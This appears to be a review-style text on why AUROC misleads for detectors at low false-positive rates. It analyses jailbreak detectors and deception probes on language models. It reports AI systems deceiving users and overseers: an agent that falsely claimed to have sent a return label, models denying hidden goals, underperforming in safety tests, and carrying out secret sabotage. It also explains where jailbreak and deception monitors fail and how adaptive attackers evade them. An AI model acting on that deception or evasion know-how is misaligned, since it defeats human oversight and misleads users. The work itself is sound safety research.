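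Comparing the same steps requires a matching undisturbed run, which is easy to produce in a simulator but usually impossible to obtain elsewhere. Even in the simulator, the match is imperfect because a stuck engine soon takes the craft off the path it follows in the undisturbed run. A high AUROC may therefore reflect the consequences of the fault rather than the fault itself. The test on undisturbed runs needs only ordinary recordings and the same labels, so a factory could apply it to its own machines.

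More severe faults are also easier to detect, just as stronger signals are for radar. When the researchers altered how far the craft moved at each step, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 for the smallest change to 0.93 for the largest. All these results come from one simulated task and one landing program.

PEDM had the best average ranking of the eight detectors but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in a set of normal data, and many faulty steps scored higher than the matching undisturbed steps but did not reach it. The first alarm came an average of 272 steps after a fault began, out of a possible 334, counting runs with no alarm as 334. For the large change in movement, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and took 297 steps to respond, while a detector that used simple statistics of recent movement had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps.

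## Jailbreak detectors and low false-positive rates, 2022 to 2026

Companies that offer language models to the public screen prompts for misuse, and nearly all of those prompts come from people who mean no harm. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would raise 50,000 false alarms at an FPR of 5% and 10,000 at 1%. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at the lower rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a screening system that refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 prompts in a million.

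As with radar, performance at FPRs this low has almost no effect on the AUROC, so security researchers needed other ways to report it.

### The case for TPR at a low FPR

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a security conference in 2022, made the best-known argument for measuring performance at low false-positive rates. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a certain record, such as a patient's, was in a model's training data. Like a detector, the attack gives each record a score. The positives are the records that the model was trained on, called members.

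"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" describes two hypothetical attacks that try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model. Attack A determines this with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are right 50.05% of the time overall, and A's AUROC is barely above 0.5. But A breaches the privacy of one person in 1,000, while B reveals almost nothing about anyone.

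A simple real attack has the opposite problem. It assumes that the records on which a model makes the smallest errors were in its training data. Against a classifier of small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time when half of the images were members of the training set. But only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members were members, while none of the 1% it rated least likely were. The attack is good at recognising non-members, which raises the right side of its ROC curve, but it does no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

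Carlini and colleagues compared it with their own Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) and with an older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images.

| Attack | Correct decisions | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest errors | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The first attack fails at low FPRs because a model makes small errors on easy images whether or not it was trained on them. LiRA corrects for this by training many models, half with the image and half without. It fits a normal distribution to the models' confidence in each half and uses the likelihood ratio as its score, which is the same score given by the Neyman-Pearson lemma for a radar receiver.

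The paper advises researchers to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and to draw the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Logarithmic axes give each factor of ten equal width, so on a horizontal axis from 0.001% to 100%, FPRs below 1% fill three fifths of the graph. On a linear axis they would fill a hundredth.

This advice also applies to jailbreak detectors, though the standard for success differs. A privacy attack succeeds if it is certain about a few people, but a detector that catches 2% of attacks gives little protection, however rarely it raises a false alarm.

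### Partial AUROC

The partial AUROC is the area under only part of the curve. D. K. McClish proposed it for medical tests in 1989. If α is the highest FPR the user can accept, it is

partial AUROC = ∫ TPR d(FPR), with the FPR running from 0 to α.

The partial AUROC up to an FPR of α is at most α, so dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range. This average is also the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative from the highest-scoring fraction α of negatives. The earlier Gaussian detector with an AUROC of 0.92 has a partial AUROC of about 0.0026 up to an FPR of 1%, so its average TPR over that range is 26%.

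*LeakBoost* (2026), a later paper on membership inference, uses the TPR at low FPRs and the partial AUROC as its main measures, and includes the full AUROC only for comparison with earlier studies. It describes the partial area as more stable than the TPR at a single point. The partial area still depends on α, so if two detectors' curves cross at a low FPR, changing α can change which detector looks better.

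### How many harmless prompts a test needs

Measuring a low FPR takes many negatives. If the true FPR is p, the chance that n independent harmless prompts raise no alarm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for side effects in small medical trials and warn against assuming that a treatment is harmless because no patient in the trial was harmed. The limits below are for a detector that has raised no false alarms.

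| Harmless prompts tested | Highest FPR compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts could therefore still raise 29,500 a day at the service with a million harmless prompts. The rate is also uncertain when a test produces a few false alarms. Five false alarms in 500 prompts is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

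The formula also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the detector will receive. If they aren't, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of jailbreak classifiers had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test.

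### Thresholds set on curated prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce harmful output that it was trained to refuse. Some detectors look for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal signals as it processes the prompt. Researchers have usually compared these detectors by AUROC. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%, at which most of the existing detectors it tested caught almost no jailbreaks.

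Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced the detector MTK. It stores a bank of harmless and malicious prompts and checks which of them a new prompt most resembles at each layer of the model. It flags the new prompt if the pattern across layers is unusual for a harmless one. They report a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5% on Llama-2. They say they took their harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and they used 200 harmless prompts to set the thresholds of the older detectors they examined.

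Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether such thresholds would work on real users' prompts. They ran four detectors on four models, with twelve families of published jailbreak prompts as the positives. Besides MTK, the detectors were:

- GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients (the directions in which it would push the model's parameters during training) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts
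- HiddenDetect, which looks for internal signs that the model is inclined to refuse
- a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, of the kind that other researchers use to look for deception.

The researchers set each threshold so that 5% of 200 Dolly prompts scored above it. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The actual false-positive rates were as follows.

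| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the realised FPR to about 9%. That could explain most of HiddenDetect's results but none of MTK's or the linear probe's, so in most cases the threshold did not transfer. The same happened with WildChat, another collection of real prompts. Thresholds set on one of the two real collections transferred better to the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, but still imperfectly.

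Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly prompts is too low for real users. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because their built-in harmless examples include other Dolly prompts. Sample size is not the cause, because when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on the same small number of ToxicChat prompts, the realised FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

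Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brings the FPR back to about 5%, but at a price. For MTK on Llama-2, the change looks like this:

| Threshold set on | FPR measured on | FPR | Average TPR over the twelve families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Dolly | about 5% | 97% |
| Dolly | ToxicChat | 24% | 97% |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 5% | 57% |

Only the negatives' scores have moved up, towards those of the attacks, so no threshold restores both the 5% and 97% rates on real prompts. A new threshold would have restored them if the scores of both classes had moved together. The old threshold therefore fails to transfer, and the detector also ranks attacks above negatives somewhat less reliably. The average AUROC of 0.935 on ToxicChat barely reflects either problem.

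### An AUROC of 0.94 and a TPR of 11%

The average TPR is 57%, but TPR also varies widely between families. The next table gives MTK's AUROC and TPR for four of them, with the threshold set to give an FPR of 5% on ToxicChat.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.94, 11% | 0.92, 0.2% | 0.98, 100% | 0.85, 3% |
| Zulu | 0.90, 3% | 0.98, 75% | 0.96, 69% | 0.87, 11% |
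| AutoDAN | 0.97, 94% | 0.98, 96% | 0.93, 11% | 0.96, 74% |
| PAIR | 0.94, 77% | 0.96, 83% | 0.98, 91% | 0.94, 73% |

On Llama-2, the MTK detector has nearly the same AUROC for SAA and PAIR attacks, but it detects seven times as many PAIR prompts as SAA prompts. On Llama-3, it detects one of 500 SAA prompts.

These combinations are possible because the AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that an attack outscores, while the TPR at a low FPR is the share of attacks that outscore nearly all of them. Suppose every prompt in an attack family scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold set at a 5% FPR misses the whole family. In general, a detector that catches nothing at an FPR of α can still have an AUROC as high as 1 − α, so an AUROC of 0.99 is compatible with a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1%.

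MTK on Llama-2 comes close to this extreme. Its TPR for SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is an increase from 27 to 38 false alarms in a sample of 500 harmless prompts. Almost 90% of the SAA prompts have scores in the same narrow range as the 11 additional harmless prompts. If the harmless and SAA scores had followed normal distributions of equal spread with the same AUROC, the TPR at an FPR of 5.4% would have been about 73%.

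Another sample of harmless prompts could easily shift the threshold by this much, so neither 11% nor 100% is a reliable estimate of how well MTK detects SAA on Llama-2. A single TPR at a low FPR can also mislead, which supports the advice to publish the whole curve. The miss on Llama-3 is more stable, because about 8% of harmless prompts score higher than the average SAA prompt there, and a slightly lower threshold would not be enough.

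The 500 SAA prompts also share the same underlying request, so the researchers built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, almost the same as before.

Tehabsim and colleagues classify MTK's misses on both models as operating-point failures because its overall ranking is good. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 fails at ranking instead, with an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA, which is far worse than guessing. The linear probe also fails at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.59.

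The distinction between an operating-point failure and a ranking failure is less clear for a company that can accept an FPR of at most 5%. Moving the threshold fixes an ordinary operating-point failure, but MTK cannot catch SAA on Llama-3 at any threshold that keeps the FPR within that limit. Its ranking is good over most of the scale but bad among the highest scores. The partial AUROC up to an FPR of 5% would be close to zero, which would show a ranking failure in the range the company can use.

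### At an FPR of 1%

The researchers consider an FPR of 1% more realistic for a public service than 5%. The next table gives the average TPR over the twelve families at intended FPRs of 1% and 5%. It also includes windowed perplexity, a simple baseline that flags text with improbable wording without using the model's internal signals.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
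| MTK | 13%, 57% | 17%, 74% | 16%, 61% | 37%, 55% |
| Linear probe | 36%, 71% | 42%, 68% | 29%, 51% | 19%, 40% |
| GradSafe | 22%, 70% | 20%, 65% | 18%, 35% | 21%, 41% |
| HiddenDetect | 8%, 49% | 1%, 9% | 1%, 9% | 27%, 53% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17%, 25% | 16%, 23% | 12%, 21% | 9%, 12% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, no internal detector catches more than 42% of attacks on average, whichever model it is used on. On Llama-3, MTK has a higher average AUROC than the linear probe (0.96 against 0.94) but catches less than half as many attacks at the 1% rate, so a developer who chose by AUROC would pick the worse detector for use at that rate.

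The baseline's average AUROC on Llama-2 is 0.57, close to guessing, but at an FPR of 1% it catches more attacks than MTK. It resembles Carlini's Attack A because it detects a few attack families almost every time and most of the others hardly at all. At the same FPR, it catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models, whereas no internal detector catches more than 10% of them on any model.

Detectors with different weaknesses can complement each other. If two detectors each have an FPR of 0.5% and the service blocks a prompt when either flags it, the combined FPR is at most 1%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, in which a probe that uses little compute classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the doubtful ones. The language model processes fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination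 misses fewer attacks than the language model alone.

Small differences in the table mean little. An FPR of 1% is five false alarms in 500, but the actual counts ranged from two to ten. The linear probe's 42% on Llama-3 came with two false alarms, and MTK's 37% on Vicuna came with ten. The average also gives families with as few as 19 prompts the same weight as families of 500.

### Changing the stored prompts

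MTK's scores depend on its bank of stored prompts, so the choice of bank can affect which attacks it catches. When the researchers redrew the bank at random and kept the same test prompts, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They could not always separate this variation from the effect of the limited number of test prompts.

A controlled experiment gave clearer evidence. The researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in the bank, either with other ordinary ones or with prompts resembling SAA, and reset the threshold each time. The table gives the TPR for SAA and the average for the other eleven families.

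| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4%, 61% | 0.2%, 79% | 44%, 47% | 1%, 56% |
| Ordinary prompts | 0%, 56% | 0.2%, 79% | 36%, 42% | 1%, 56% |
| Prompts resembling SAA | 71%, 56% | 100%, 73% | 32%, 10% | 100%, 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change took the detector from missing almost every attack in the family to catching all of them, but it detected the other families somewhat less well. On Mistral, the change made every result worse. A developer who learns of a new attack and adds examples of it to the bank would therefore have to retest all the other families.

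The published MTK results may also be better than those a typical bank would produce. A random seed in the released software determines the bank, the sample of attacks and part of the detector. Across 50 seeds, the one Zhang's group had configured gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but recommend reporting results for several banks.

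### When an opponent chooses the positives

These results come from open models with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and may not hold for the much larger models that companies now offer. The researchers also had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and HiddenDetect to text-only use, so they warn against treating their comparison as a ranking of detectors. A missed prompt does not always lead to harm. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only three contained harmful information that someone could act on.

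The study is lenient in assuming that attackers submit published prompts and do not try to evade the detector. Diseases are not designed to escape medical tests, so the ill patients in a fair sample resemble those tested later. But attackers can search for prompts that score low, and the positives in use then come from a distribution that the test did not include.

Attackers, like fraudsters, can change the mix of attacks without inventing new ones. On Llama-3, MTK's average true-positive rate is 74% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but if every attacker used SAA, its true-positive rate would be 0.2%.

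Huber could guarantee a minimum TPR because his opponent controlled only a small share of the readings. A person who writes jailbreaks controls all of the positives, so the guaranteed TPR is zero, and a high TPR on published attacks sets no lower limit on the TPR against new ones. A low TPR on published attacks is more informative to a company, because anyone can reuse a published attack that works.

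This is less of a problem for the FPR, since honest users are not trying to raise false alarms. A company can measure the FPR on its own traffic and reset the threshold when the rate drifts, but for the TPR it can only keep testing against new attacks. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on one collection of prompts and tested them on different ones, including longer conversations and attacks generated by an automated search. Their work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind now uses with Gemini, but they write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

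## Deception probes on new kinds of text, 2025 to 2026

A false statement from a language model can look exactly like a true one. For example, two models may give the same denial of having a secret goal when only one of them is telling the truth. Researchers therefore look for signs of deception inside the model, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

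A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list h of up to several thousand numbers, the activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b.

Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by logistic regression on responses they have labelled honest or deceptive. They often average a response's token scores into a single score. The probe adds little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

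### Training on instructed lies

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused its training data and describe it in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Each training pair places the same true fact under two system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one describing the model as an honest assistant and the other as a deceptive one. The fact stops five words before its end, so the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. Because the fact is worded identically in both versions, any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt.

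Goldowsky-Dill's group then tested the probe on models that concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose in safety tests, or played characters with a reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and Bajwa and Poesio give 0.964 for the role-play. So a probe trained on short facts worked on longer and quite different texts. Later researchers tried other changes and got worse results.

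### Pirates, robots and sarcasm

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models. The models answered 1,000 factual questions, once when told to be honest and once when told to answer falsely. On questions held out from training, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every size. Kumar then told the models to write in one of eight styles and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each.

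| Parameters | AUROC, no added style | AUROC, average of eight styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

Each AUROC compares honest and deceptive answers in the same style, so these are ranking failures that a new threshold would not fix. Kumar attributes them to the probes' reliance on superficial cues in a narrow set of training texts. The largest model follows style instructions most closely, so it removes those cues most thoroughly.

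To test this, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data for two of the models and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. But the second experiment also used a different layer of the larger model, and most of the recovery came with that change.

| Probe for the 27-billion model | AUROC on the four unseen styles |
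|---|---|
| Layer 27, one style in training | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, one style in training | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, five styles in training | 0.983 |

Varied training data helped, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the rise in AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983. The original test would have been little help in choosing a layer, because the AUROC on unstyled text was above 0.99 at both layers.

The probes did even worse on a new kind of deception than on a new style of text. Kumar's other datasets consist of role-play and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The AUROCs for the largest model were as follows:

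| Trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on answers against belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers against belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe scores the honest answer higher in 85% of pairs. Reversing the probe would not fix this, because it would then fail on the lies it was trained to detect.

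*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), an analysis of 2,000 probes, also casts doubt on a universal deception detector. Matching the training prompts to the type of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108 on average. On one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still poor.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Between 29% and 41% of the answers that Kumar labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked this, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.998 for both correct and false answers. The probe was detecting that the model had been told to deceive, whether or not it did. This could help detect an intention to deceive, but it is not evidence that the probe would detect a model that lies without instructions.

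von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined this problem with role-play. They had three models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, they rebuilt several older probes, including one of Goldowsky-Dill's trained on the paired facts and another trained on role-play.

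At first, the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could distinguish them using only the prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they asked for a sum in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the answer "[11]" has the requested brackets but the wrong sum, while "(13)" has the correct sum but the wrong brackets.

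| Probe | AUROC, different prompts | AUROC, same prompt | AUROC, brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, paired facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first column is misleading in the same way as the pooled X-ray results, where a network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia. Both of these older probes seem to partly measure disobedience, since in the last column they tend to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more honest.

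The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt demands a wrong answer, so obeying the prompt no longer always coincides with answering truthfully. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect result in the brackets test is unsurprising, because they designed the data to remove that confusion. The 0.976 for characters is better evidence. The researchers expect other confusions to remain, and they tested only single exchanges.

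Their labels are also open to dispute. If a model plays a flat-earther at someone's request and calls the Earth flat, von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and because users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. Someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive could reasonably prefer a probe that gives such answers a low score.

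### Two reasons for a low TPR

Like a jailbreak detector, a probe that monitors every response of a widely used model must raise few false alarms. Two studies from 2026 found low TPRs at low FPRs, but the causes differed.

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Goldowsky-Dill's. The AUROC was between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out pairs from the training data. They then tested the probes on two existing sets of deceptive text. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.99 on the first, a set of 54 examples in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the situation described in the prompt. It was between 0.55 and 0.71 on the second, Goldowsky-Dill's role-play set of 742 examples, in which the honest and deceptive answers differ. They suggest that the first set was easier because, as in training, only the prompt distinguishes honest from deceptive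 examples.

The next table gives the results for both sets together. The last column gives the TPR that would correspond to each AUROC if honest and deceptive scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

| Probe | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR expected from the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.722 | 7.5% | 7% |
| Difference of class averages, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% | 5% |
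| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 0.685 | 5.5% | 5% |
| Difference of class averages, average over tokens | 0.679 | 1.8% | 5% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% | 2% |

Guessing would give a TPR of 1%. The probes rank the responses so poorly that a TPR of a few per cent is about what to expect, so the low TPR is a ranking failure. Bajwa and Poesio think the smaller model is the most plausible reason their best AUROC for role-play is 0.706 rather than 0.964, but they did not run the same probes on a larger one.

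Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found the opposite combination, a high AUROC with a low TPR. They gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure with problems such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote a text file, sent that under the original filename, and told the user it had sent the label. A language model compared each agent's reports with a record of the agent's actions and labelled the misleading ones.

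The researchers fed finished transcripts into an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The main probe is meant to detect explicit false claims. Its AUROC was 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini agents, 37 with such claims and 295 without.

| Intended FPR per turn | Deceptive runs detected | TPR | TPR expected from the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 19% | 71% |
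| 2% | 21 of 37 | 57% | 79% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 89% |

With so few deceptive runs, the true TPR in the first row could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%, which is still far below 71%. The ranking is good overall but poor among the highest scores. For a team that can accept an FPR of 5%, this is an operating-point failure that a lower threshold would fix, but no threshold catches most of the deceptive runs while keeping the FPR within 1%.

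The FPR in the table is the share of harmless turns that raise an alarm, while the TPR is the share of whole deceptive runs that do. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so an FPR of 1% per turn could in principle mean alarms in 16% of honest runs. The AUROC rules this out if it compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. At the 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 deceptive runs score too low to raise an alarm, so any honest run that raises one scores higher than all 30. If a share f of honest runs raised alarms, the AUROC would be at least (30/37) × f below 1. It is only 0.021 below 1, so f is at most 2.6%. The same reasoning gives no limit at the 5% threshold, because no deceptive run scores below it. The TPR of 100% may therefore come with alarms in far more than 5% of honest runs.

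This probe also differs from the others in what it can detect, because it uses activations from GLM as GLM processes a transcript that Gemini wrote. Those activations may reflect a mismatch between a report and the record, but they contain no direct trace of Gemini's own activations when it wrote the report.

### Whether a signal exists

Researchers who report only AUROC are often studying something other than how a detector would perform in use. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied how well a model's activations separate lies from honest answers, and which kinds of lie, layers and probes make the separation clearer. They chose AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. They acknowledge that a detector in use needs a strict limit on false alarms, and leave that to future work.

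One of their results shows why AUROC suits this purpose. They trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on cases where Mistral-Small-3.1-24B falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Five types of probe, each at two layers, had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. At the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5, they caught at most 1% of the lies. An AUROC of 0.12 means that a probe separated lies from honest answers fairly well but usually scored the honest answers higher, which the TPR alone would not show. A new probe trained on half of these cases, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, had an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.95 on the other half.

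The default threshold can also make a bad probe look good. In a game where the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, one probe caught 90% of lies although its AUROC was only 0.44. Under Sameni's formula, the AUROC can't be lower than sensitivity times specificity, so the probe's specificity was at most 0.49, and it must have flagged at least half of the honest answers.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an even sharper reversal. At the last layer, truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had AUROCs near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000. The last layer contained the necessary information, but training only on compliant contexts produced a rule that gave the wrong answer in the new contexts.

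A high AUROC from a newly trained probe shows that something in the activations separates the two classes, but that something may not be deception. The probes that von Klinski's group tested could separate true from false answers by using the system prompt, so establishing that a deception signal exists also requires tests in which such clues are useless.

AUROC is a poor guide to whether a probe is fit for use. If every published probe has an AUROC of about 0.99, researchers cannot use AUROC to show that a new probe is better. Reporting the TPR at fixed low FPRs, as Carlini's group recommended for privacy attacks, would allow the comparison. It would also have distinguished the probe in AgentDecept from one with the same AUROC and a TPR of 71%. Moustafa and colleagues' defence holds for the study of activations, but not for a paper that recommends a probe as a monitor.

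### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and they trained probes on 152,980 of them. Half the transcripts contain a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply is sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, whether or not the earlier answer was honest, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising that the earlier answer was a lie. Some probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

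The researchers tested the probes on agents that did an ordinary computing job while secretly carrying out an assigned harmful task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's visible actions. The difference was much larger at an FPR of 1%. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one probe outperformed a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model, by flagging 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began.

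The AUROC kept rising as the researchers added training data, up to the full set. This supports Kumar's view that narrow training data causes many of the failures more convincingly than his own experiment with styles does. The test was also demanding, since most of the training transcripts are simple conversations, while the agents' runs are long sequences of actions.

However, the researchers chose each threshold for the 1% comparison from the honest steps in the same test, so the comparison measures the ranking among the highest scores and does not test whether a threshold would transfer. In another test, they did carry a threshold over. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it, and the probe caught 94% of the lies with a realised FPR of 3%. Long runs were harder. On a second benchmark, the researchers had to ask the agent specifically about a hidden side task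 to avoid false positives, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

They also trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud company to business customers, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with customers on a free plan. At an FPR of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers. When free customers asked about the goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in those conversations the model may not, in effect, believe that it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would find almost no sign of the goal, even with a probe that ranks lies to business customers almost perfectly.

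## Measures proposed to show degradation, 2006 to 2026

How much researchers can learn about changes in a detector by retesting it on a new population depends on the measure they use. If a new scanner has raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUROC will stay the same. So will the TPR at a low FPR, if the researcher picks a new threshold to reach that FPR. Since 2006, researchers in medicine and machine learning have proposed other measures, most of which specify something that an ROC curve leaves open, such as the threshold, the prevalence or the cost of each error.

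### The old threshold on new data

The simplest proposal is to keep the threshold fixed and compare the FPR and TPR on the old and new populations. For the Gaussian detector with its threshold at 2.326, adding 1 to every score raises the FPR from 1% to 9.2% and the TPR from 37% to 75%. This comparison requires labelled cases from the new population and a record of the threshold.

*ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1* (Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2020) recommends replacing the ROC curve with a classification plot, which shows the TPR and FPR at each threshold. It examined 86 studies that tested a prediction model on new patients. Of these, 53 showed an ROC curve, and only one marked several thresholds on it. The paper's example is a model that estimates whether a patient's lymph nodes still contain tumour after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. The model had an AUROC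 of 0.77 on new patients. At a risk threshold of 20%, which earlier researchers had considered reasonable, its TPR was 99% and its FPR 93%, so surgeons using that threshold would operate on nearly everyone.

Roberts and colleagues propose condensing the comparison into one number, a drift score. With scores between 0 and 1, it is

drift = ∫ [(TPR_new(t) − TPR_old(t))² + (FPR_new(t) − FPR_old(t))²] dt,

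with the threshold t running from 0 to 1. They also propose a matrix of distances between score distributions. Their distance, the 2-Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to move the scores in one distribution to turn it into another. For two normal distributions with equal spread, it is the difference between their means.

The next table shows both ideas applied to the Gaussian detector. The distances are on the original scale, while the drift score uses a scale compressed so that −4 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1.

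| | Both classes up by 1 | Both classes down by 1 | Only the positives down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the classes, old population | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance between the classes, new population | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance the negatives moved | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance the positives moved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drift score | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.027 |

The matrix separates the two kinds of failure well. A new threshold will help in the first two columns, where the classes have moved but are still 2 apart, but not in the last column, where they have moved closer together. In Roberts's own example, each class moved by 0.38 between the validation and test data, while the classes were only 0.04 apart on the validation data. Any threshold chosen on the validation data was therefore unlikely to suit the test data.

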